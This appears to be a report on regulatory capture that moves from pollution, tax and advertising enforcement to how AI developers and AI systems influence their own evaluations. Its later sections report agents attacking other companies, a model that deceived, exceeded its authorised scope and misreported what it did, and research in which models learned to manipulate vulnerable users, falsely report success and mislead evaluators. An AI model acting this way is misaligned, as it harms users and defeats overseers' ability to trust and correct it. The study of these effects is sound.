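Friendly officials may come to see things as the company does. Ayres and Braithwaite model this with an agency that gives some weight to the factory's costs. Suppose each ton of pollution removed is worth $50,000 to the public. If the factory evades, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons, worth $1.25 million, but costs the factory another $2 million. An agency that cares only about the public will enforce strictly. Once it gives the factory's costs more than about 38% of the weight in its decision, it will let the evasion continue,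 and the factory has no reason to cooperate.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is *tripartism*, which adds a public interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If the regulator overlooks a violation, the group can expose it or take the company to court itself. Several Australian states had introduced something similar for workplace safety. Elected union representatives could accompany the inspector, read the report and pursue a violation if the inspector did not.

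Companies might win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to see the same information, so that a group that goes easy on a company risks losing its seat to a competitor. They prefer this to adding a fourth party to watch the third. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* replies that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that groups with such powers may not serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the groups will often have their own interests. They suggest, for example, that car rental firms could help enforce quality standards for cars. A rental firm wants reliable cars, as other buyers do, but it may not care whether they last twenty years.

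Tripartism also needs a third party with the money and expertise to take part. Workers often have a union, but Ayres and Braithwaite admit it is hard to think of an equivalent for corporate tax. In the dispute over the minimum tax, for example, nobody was in a good position to challenge the Treasury's notices in court.

The scheme's designers meant it mainly for enforcing rules that lawmakers had already settled, and thought that writing rules would require wider participation. A group that can sue a factory for exceeding a limit can do little once the limit has been raised. To stop companies from shaping a rule, outsiders need a right to challenge changes to it. Paris, Brussels and Madrid won such a challenge, but the EU's highest court decided in 2022 that they had no right to bring it. Their victory probably still helped to bring the road limit down.

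A broad right to sue has a drawback too, since companies can also use it, and most have more lawyers. If anyone may challenge any change to a rule, a carmaker can delay a stricter test for as long as campaigners can delay a looser one. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to give a single group the seat partly to avoid delay. Making information public is a protection with fewer drawbacks, and groups can do little without it. In Gujarat, people living downwind of a factory could not read its audit report.

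### When do large fines work?

Taiwan threatened Meta with fines larger than its profit there, and Meta complied. This seems to contradict Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that very large fines encourage companies to subvert enforcement rather than comply.

Their model, somewhat simplified, comes down to one comparison. Let K be the cost of complying, p the chance that the overseer catches a violation, F the fine, and X the cost of blocking the fine. A company that breaks the rule and gets caught will either pay F or spend X, whichever is less. It therefore complies if

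K < p × (the smaller of F and X).

Suppose complying with a rule costs a company 10, the fine for breaking it is 180, and blocking the fine costs 30. If the overseer catches 10% of violations, breaking the rule and blocking any fine costs 3 on average, so the company breaks the rule, and a larger fine would not change that. If the overseer catches half, breaking the rule costs 15 on average, so the company complies. A fine of 25 would have been enough, but the larger fine does no harm because a company that complies has no fine to block. In this model, large fines lead to subversion only when the company still prefers to break the rule.

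All three conditions probably favoured Taiwan. Officials were likely to detect violations, because they could check whether Meta had verified a particular advertiser and had their own ways of finding scam ads. Blocking the fines looked difficult, because the law was already in force and Meta had used up much of the officials' patience. Complying was cheap, because Meta could introduce verification quickly and recover much of the lost revenue elsewhere.

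According to Reuters (2025), Meta calculated that 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules on false advertising or banned products. At $180,000 each, 1,900 fines would have cost Meta as much as it earned from those ads in a year. Nobody knows what it would have cost to block the fines, so this part of the explanation is a guess. Taiwan has also rarely had to carry out its threat, and a company that came to doubt it might become less careful.

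The audit experiment in Gujarat supports the idea that detection and punishment must go together. When audits became more honest, the board was more likely to learn of violations at every plant. But it punished mild violations lightly. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the rest hardly changed. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

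Microsoft was in a very different position from Meta. Accepting the IRS's view of the rules would have cost it billions, and lobbying Congress to limit the agency's powers was cheap by comparison. Threatening a larger penalty would only have given Microsoft more reason to lobby. When compliance is this expensive, an overseer has to be hard to block, but the IRS depends on Congress for its budget and powers.

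Severe penalties have a drawback even when they work. Overseers make mistakes, and a company that expects huge fines for things it did not do has reason to build up its political influence whether it complies or not. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and escalate towards severe sanctions if a company does not respond. They argue that a regulator with a severe sanction in reserve will seldom have to use it. Starting with persuasion lets a company correct an honest mistake at little expense, but it also lets a company like Meta ask for another extension.

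### Rules that stop at a border

Meta found Taiwan's rule cheap to obey partly because the unwanted conduct moved to places where the rule did not apply. Such displacement also makes a rule look easier to impose than it would be elsewhere.

Suppose verification in one small country blocks ads that bring in 100 a year, and Meta recovers 80 by showing them in other countries. Complying costs 20, so if breaking the rule would cost 50, Meta complies. If every country introduced the same rule, Meta couldn't recover the revenue elsewhere. Complying would then cost 100 in each country, and a penalty of 50 would no longer be enough. Meta would also have much more reason to lobby. Its staff seem to have seen it this way, since in one strategy document they called having to verify all advertisers worldwide a "black swan", meaning an unlikely catastrophe. Taiwan's success is therefore weak evidence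 that the same fines would work for a worldwide rule.

Rules can also leave gaps when they treat old products differently from new ones, or large factories differently from small ones. Carmakers could sell older diesel models without a road test for two years after new models had to pass it. In Gujarat, the audit requirement depended partly on how much waste water a factory produced, and some factories could avoid an audit by staying below 25,000 litres a day. An owner just above that threshold would have had a reason to get below it, though nobody has shown that any did.

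Governments could close the gaps by adopting the same rule together, but they would have to agree first, and the most reluctant government could insist on a weak version. A lobbyist who wants to weaken advertiser verification in thirty countries also has to persuade thirty governments, but only one committee if those countries have handed it the decision. When that committee makes a mistake, the mistake applies everywhere, and nobody can look to a neighbouring country to see what a better rule would have achieved. Ayres and Braithwaite make a similar argument for sometimes regulating only some of the companies in an industry, so that the unregulated companies provide a check if the regulator makes a mistake or serves the industry. Meta could measure the effect of verification in Taiwan partly because most of the world did not yet require it.

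## How do AI developers influence the tests their models must pass?

An AI developer often writes the safety standard for its own models, runs the tests and decides whether a bad result should stop a release. The factories in Gujarat had less control, because they chose their own auditors but did not set the pollution limits.

Outsiders have some say too. Customers and investors look at public benchmarks, independent organisations test some models, and the European Union has begun to regulate the most capable ones. Developers can also influence these outside tests.

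### Who sets the criteria?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the company's own models. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject their recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

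Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can approve a model of doubtful safety by moving a threshold, judging the safeguards good enough or overruling its Safety Advisory Group. None of these steps requires an outsider's consent, so OpenAI mostly risks damage to its reputation if the change looks self-serving.

A developer has less control over a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks that another organisation usually runs. But the developer may be a paying customer of that organisation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their independence. These cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

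### Industry's part in the EU's rules

The EU AI Act states broad requirements and leaves much of the detail to technical standards and a code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the process for writing the standards. A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts those for "high-risk" systems, such as those that courts or schools use. Academics and campaigners may join, but most members come from industry, as they did on the tobacco committee that the Netherlands left. The European Commission can issue its own specifications only if this process fails.

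The standards also leave developers a good deal of freedom. For example, they describe how to measure accuracy but set no minimum for putting a system on the market. A single minimum could hardly suit every use the law covers, but without any minimum, a developer whose system gets 80% of cases right can decide that 80% is enough.

The standards are late, and Gardhouse and colleagues call this a key reason why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. While the standards are delayed, companies benefit much as they would from weak ones, but this does not show that the industry members caused the delay.

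General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate code of practice. More than a thousand participants worked on it for nine months under independent chairs, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Act gives developers the leading role in drafting, with everyone else in a supporting role. Near the end of the drafting, critics complained that several large American developers had privileged access and too much influence on the text. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an article that Oueslati co-wrote for this complaint, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

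At least one requirement became weaker during drafting. Fortune (2025) reported that testing whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from mandatory to voluntary. By 2026, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta still refuses to sign and publicly opposes it, which suggests that the final text contains at least one requirement Meta would rather not meet.

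### What is it worth to change a benchmark?

In their model of AI benchmarks, Esposito and Zhang let a developer spend money in three ways. It can improve its AI model, tune the model to the benchmark's peculiarities, or influence the benchmark's design. In the terms used here, these are complying, gaming and shaping. The developer's profit is

R(s) − C(e_q, e_b) − κ(ℓ),

where R(s) is the reward for a score of s, C is the cost of real improvement (e_q) and of tuning (e_b), and κ is the cost of influence effort ℓ. Influence changes the weight ω of each test item:

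ω = ω₀ + λ × ℓ × a.

Here ω₀ is the weight the item would otherwise have, a indicates whether the item favours this developer, and λ measures how open the benchmark's design is to influence. If λ is zero, lobbying the benchmark's designers has no effect.

Esposito and Zhang do not specify how the weights enter the score. The simplest assumption is that the score is a weighted average. Suppose a benchmark weights coding and law equally, and a developer's model gets 90% of the coding items and 60% of the legal items right. Its score is 75. If each unit of influence effort moves two percentage points of weight from law to coding, each unit raises the score by 0.6 points. If a point is worth $10 million to the developer, a unit of effort is worth $6 million.

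Suppose also that each unit of influence costs more than the last. The first costs $1 million, the second $3 million, then $5 million, $7 million and so on. The developer buys three units and stops, because the fourth would cost more than it brings in. The table shows what happens when either the stakes or the openness of the design doubles.

| Value of one point | Weight moved per unit of effort | Units bought | Final weight on coding | Score |
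| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 2 points | 3 | 56% | 76.8 |
| $20 million | 2 points | 6 | 62% | 78.6 |
| $10 million | 4 points | 6 | 74% | 82.2 |
| $20 million | 4 points | 12 | 98% | 89.4 |

The AI model is the same in every row. Doubling the stakes doubles the effort. Doubling the openness also doubles the effort, and each unit of effort then moves twice as much weight, so the total shift is four times as large. The exact numbers depend on the invented costs, but Esposito and Zhang also derive the general result that the incentive to influence a benchmark grows with the stakes and with λ. An evaluator can rarely lower the stakes, since it does not control what customers or regulators do with a score. It has more control over how easily a developer can change the benchmark's design.

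Esposito and Zhang think developers more often influence which items a benchmark includes, which failures it doesn't count and when it drops old items than how it weights them. Leaving an item out has the same effect on the score as giving it a weight of zero.

The model includes only one developer at a time. In reality, a rival that is better at law would seek the opposite change in the weights, and their efforts might partly cancel out. They would not cancel out if all developers wanted the same change, such as dropping a safety test that every current model fails. Esposito and Zhang also have no data on influence, since their data cover what experts earn for writing and checking difficult AI tasks.

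### Publishing the questions and publishing the procedures

People who distrust a benchmark often ask for more transparency. Esposito and Zhang argue that the effect depends on what the evaluator publishes. Live test items lose their value once developers can train on them, while published procedures make the evaluator more accountable. They describe a benchmark's validity, meaning how well it distinguishes better models from worse ones, with an equation:

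next year's validity = (1 − δ) × this year's validity + A.

A benchmark loses a share δ of its validity each year, and new items add A. Suppose validity starts at 100, δ is 20% while the items are secret, and A is 20. Validity then stays at 100. If publishing the items raises δ to 50%, validity falls to 70 after a year. If the evaluator keeps the items secret but publishes who writes them, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old items, outside criticism may push it to do better work. If that raises A to 30, validity rises to 110 after a year.

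Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of both effects and do not measure either. The contrast is also less sharp than their equations imply, because they count tuning a model to a benchmark's format or scoring rule as a form of exposure, and an evaluator that publishes its methods reveals some of the information developers need to do this. If the test items are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are fair and have to rely heavily on the evaluator's independence.

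Keeping test items secret may not bring scores closer to what users experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulated a market with 13 benchmarks and compared each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs it matched best. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten and widened it on three. In the simulation, a private benchmark weights skills somewhat differently from its public version. The private clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose although the models served doctors no better. Whether real private benchmarks have such a bias is unknown.

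### A simulated evaluator that sells access

The same researchers used their simulation to study evaluator capture. Six fictional developers compete for 40 monthly rounds, dividing their budgets between research, safety and product work. Simulated customers, investors, journalists and a regulator react to the scores and to accidents. In the capture version, the evaluator becomes a company that depends on the developers for income, with these changes:

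- Developers pay a fee for each submission and can make up to ten per round, of which only the best counts.
- Developers that pay learn much of a new benchmark's hidden weighting in advance.
- Some developers get extra money for submissions from a parent company.
- The evaluator keeps the fees and can also receive money from investors.

The developers, investors and regulator followed fixed rules in 30 pairs of runs, and language models made their decisions in two more pairs.

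With fixed rules, capture made the market more concentrated, as one would expect if the richest developers buy the most submissions, but chance alone would produce an effect that large about a fifth of the time. With language models, the market became less concentrated, and the leading developer lost an average of 3.7 percentage points of market share.

Another hypothesis was that capture would shift customers towards developers that invest in safety. Apex, a developer with much less money from its parent than the richest two, gained about 8 percentage points of market share, but it cut the share of its budget spent on safety by 2.2 percentage points. Average safety spending also fell slightly. The researchers think Apex gained because it was well placed to use the extra submissions and early access, regardless of its attitude to safety.

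The gap between scores and user satisfaction grew in both language-model runs, as the researchers had predicted. This is weak support for their prediction, because counting only the best of several noisy scores raises scores by design. The researchers also removed the usual delay in publishing scores to make the effect as likely as possible to appear. They acknowledge that two runs cannot establish the size of any effect and can barely establish its direction. The simulation is mainly useful as a warning that it is hard to guess who would benefit from a captured evaluator.

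### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, anyone can type in a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model before publishing the score of one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

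A developer can raise its model's published score through luck alone by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose 27 identical copies of a model each have a true score of 1,200, and chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points. The highest of the 27 measured scores will be about 1,220 on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

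LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This is true, but a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from that error. LMArena's better argument is that this advantage shrinks towards zero as people keep voting after a model's release. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

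Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for ten versions in its summary of the simulation, and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, a value that Singh and colleagues had simply chosen. LMArena seems to have the better case on the effect of luck.

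Testing many versions also helps a developer in a way that doesn't depend on luck. Versions of a model differ in quality, and a developer that tests 27 can find the one that Arena's voters like most. LMArena considers this a good thing, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. That is true if the qualities that win votes also make a model useful, but Singh and colleagues found some evidence that they may not. When they trained a model on more data from the Arena, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to the Arena.

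Developers who tested many versions were gaming the rules if the rules already allowed it, and shaping them if they had got the rules written that way. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was possible. They also suggest that LMArena may have made a series of concessions to large developers, but they have no record of Meta or Google asking for one.

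The clearest attempt to change the rules came from the critics. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They began their study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rivals' models. They asked LMArena to ban developers from withdrawing scores and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

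LMArena did neither, and instead planned to state that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. The label accounts for luck, but developers can still pick the version that voters like best. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had complained that LMArena's first, shorter reply did not address this kind of cherry-picking. He added that when developers can hide their failed attempts, the public loses useful information about how well they are doing.

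### OpenAI's changes to its own rules

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective.

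One argument for such a clause is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, a developer that holds back loses customers and prevents little harm. But if every developer adopts the same clause, the least careful one can loosen the rules for all of them, and each could truthfully say it was only responding to a competitor.

Common standards would reduce this problem, and OpenAI plans to develop some with other leading developers, "with or without government support". Developers could then no longer use each other's releases as an excuse, but they would still be writing the standards themselves.

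In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it, and may define catastrophic risk differently. The new document also relies on legal thresholds for computing power, which OpenAI cannot change on its own.

By August, OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and others, and its new model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra that month but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It also said that its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls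 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was introducing new requirements that vary with the level of risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI was rewriting its rules while it had a model waiting for release, which gave it a reason to write rules that the model could pass. But the explanation is plausible too, since few people in 2023 were planning for AI agents that break into other companies. The pause also delayed OpenAI, and the company said it was strengthening its monitoring and containment of models, which suggests that the rules were becoming stricter. To settle the question, we would need to know whether Astra, with the safeguards it had in September, would have passed under the old framework.

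### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done.

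OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests, and it could have decided that a small shortfall did not matter, but it gave up a planned release instead. This is good evidence that developers do not always adjust the criterion to fit the product. The tests also detected the problem, although a deceptive model might have tried to influence them.

Holding the model back probably cost OpenAI less than it would have at other times, because the company already had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Releasing the model would also have been risky. OpenAI's agents had already attacked other companies, and in the summer Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against developers that did not slow down, according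 to TechSpot. Another agent that exceeded its instructions could have hurt OpenAI far more than a missed launch.

A company with no recent release and no past scandal would face a harder choice. Outsiders would also struggle to judge that choice, because they can't tell from a phrase like "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far the model fell below it.

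## How can an AI system influence its own evaluation?

An AI system can come to influence its evaluators without anyone planning it, whereas when a company gets a rule changed, someone there has usually decided to try. This can happen because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including behaviour that affects the people who give the scores.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, a *reward function* assigns a number to each result, and training makes the actions with high numbers more likely. A programmer can write a reward function for a simple game, but can hardly write one for being a good assistant. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The reward function is the criterion,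 and the people who rate the answers are overseers.

### A child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask

Developers usually learn the reward function first and then train the system on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what can go wrong when a system is still learning its reward function while it acts to maximise it.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so adopting it earns the child a reward of 10, while adopting medicine earns 1. If the child wants the most reward and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it will ask the mother. The child is supposed to learn its goal from a parent, but it has chosen the goal itself by choosing whom to ask.

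A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with. To test for this, take any strategy π the learner might follow and average the goals it could learn, weighting each by its probability:

expected goal under π = sum over all histories h of P(h | π) × (goal learned from h).

A history is everything the learner does and observes. The process is *unriggable* if the average is the same for every strategy at every stage of learning. In the example, the process is riggable because the average is "banker" if the child asks the mother and "doctor" if the child asks the father.

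*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger property. The goal must depend only on facts about the world, and the learner's actions may affect only how much it learns about those facts. This would be true if the parents always agreed and the child did not know their opinion, because either parent would reveal the same answer.

A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. Suppose a child takes its career goal from one parent's answer, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child has a 50% chance of each answer whichever parent it asks, so its choice cannot change the expected result. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's goal depends on which parent it asks.

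Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show how an agent can gain by changing its goal even when the expected goal stays the same. A coin decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two goals, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent gains by swapping, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win. An agent that normally wins half its games could raise its expected score from 0.5 to nearly 1. An overseer who checked only whether the expected goal had changed would not detect the swap.

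### What an agent will give up to get an easier goal

In a riggable process, the learner may even accept a loss to get the goal it prefers. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. It would accept a loss of up to 9 points. The child weighs the loss from shaping its goal against the reward from an easier goal, much as a company compares the cost of lobbying with the cost of compliance.

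Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. An agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Until it asked a parent, the agent treated both careers as equally likely to be right. For comparison, a second agent's goal was fixed as the career the mother would name if asked. The table shows both agents' scores, judged by the mother's answer.

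| What the parents would say | What the first agent learned to do | Reward it expected | Reward by the mother's answer | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother, then to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoid both parents and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and they may disagree | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
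| Unknown, but they agree | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent wasted steps asking a question whose answer it already knew, because banking would become its official goal only when it heard the answer. In the second row, it avoided the question because, as long as nobody had told it to become a doctor, it could count the money at half value, which was worth more to it than the stethoscope.

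These results apply to an agent that considers how its actions will affect its goal. They show that a riggable process creates an opportunity and that a very simple agent can learn to use it on a grid, but not that a language model does the same. Fixing the reward function before training removes some of the opportunity, but that opportunity returns if developers keep collecting feedback on the latest version of a model and retraining it.

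Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Developers who want to rule out rigging must therefore define the goal correctly in advance and give up the chance to fix a mistake later. Legislators face a similar choice when they put a rule into a statute that is hard to amend.

### Which preferences count if a system can change them?

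Unlike the parents in the example, real people change their minds, and an AI system may be part of the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the system breaks even after two theories and is 100 ahead after three. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

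Counting only Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out believing them, the system will keep him a believer, and it will convert him back if he stops. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each, though five are enough to show the difficulty.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
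| Those the person has at each moment | Later approval can outweigh the original objection |
| Those the person has at the end | The original objection counts for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | The system holds the person to views they might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system cannot help the person develop better ones |
| All those the person might come to have | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

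RLHF resembles the second row, because people usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

Making a system short-sighted does not solve the problem either. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to spend time converting Bob, but it may show him clickbait, which gets a click now and loses his trust later. Optimizing over a longer period would discourage the clickbait but would also make converting him worthwhile.

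We cannot tell from the mathematics which preferences are legitimate. The numbers in Bob's example would also fit a man who hates running until a trainer gets him to enjoy it, and most people would approve of the trainer. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can make the same influence seem desirable. They define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with and without the system, but nobody can observe both, a problem that historians of regulatory capture also face. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes count and when.

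### What models learned from simulated users

The theory identifies ways a model could influence its own evaluation. To show that a model learns to use them, researchers have to train one and compare its behaviour before and after training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. They tried four kinds of conversation:

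- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did it, they had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them did it.
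- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Agreeing with users is gaming, because the model meets their existing standard for a thumbs-up without helping them. The false report about the booking is an example of managing the evidence. The advice about smoking comes closest to shaping, because the model changed what users did and so how they would later judge it. However, it changed the conditions under which users gave their ratings but not the rating system itself.

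Not everybody would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran the therapy experiment again with a mixture of users. Some users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while others' implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. An evaluator who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

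The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

These experiments are good evidence that the model learned the tendency in training, because it showed almost no problematic behavior beforehand in most of the settings. They are weak evidence about how often real products manipulate people, because the users were simulated, Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice scenario unrealistic, and the model is tiny by 2026 standards.

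*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers rewarded other models for answering questions correctly or for writing programs that passed every test. These models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, their explanations were not very convincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer that selected models by human approval could therefore reject the more accurate one.

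*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that misalignment emerges when language models compete for an audience. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how RLHF can strengthen a model's misaligned biases. Both support the point that people's approval is a risky training target, though neither shows a model getting an official evaluation standard changed.

### Do rubrics stop models from favouring their own answers?

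Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Models tend to favour their own answers, which researchers call *self-preference*. One proposed remedy is to have the judge mark each answer against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this works.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models answer the same tasks and judge one another. They chose two sets of tasks for which a computer can check whether a verdict is right. Answers in IFEval have to follow instructions such as using no commas, and programs in LiveCodeBench have to pass tests.

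They then looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures, its self-preference ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient with everyone.

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. Even so, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, and a judge that rarely passes other models' failures can reach a high ratio by passing a modest number of its own. A strong programmer's errors may also be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

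The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were close to it, and only two were statistically significant.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that partly concern matters of judgement, such as tone. An ordinary program can't check these, so they took the majority verdict of five models as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, which could change its place in a ranking of leading models, and one small model gave itself almost 11. Self-preference is common, but four judges were significantly harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models.

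In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) found no sign that models favored their own answers when grading. Lin had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded every answer three times.

| Judge | Average score for Luna's answers | Average score for Sonnet's answers |
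| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 86.4% |

Lin describes each judge as rating the other's answers slightly higher, but on these figures both rated Sonnet's slightly higher. The differences are tiny either way.

The papers may conflict less than they seem to, because Lin compares average scores while Pombal and colleagues look only at failures. Suppose a model loses 13% of the available marks, roughly as in Lin's study. If the judge wrongly gives back 30% of those marks to its own answers and 20% to others', the ratio is 1.5, but self-preference raises its average score by only 1.3 percentage points, about the size of the gaps Lin treats as noise. Lin's study could therefore have detected a very strong self-preference but perhaps not a moderate one. Lin also cautions that a study with one model per family cannot rule out the bias in general.

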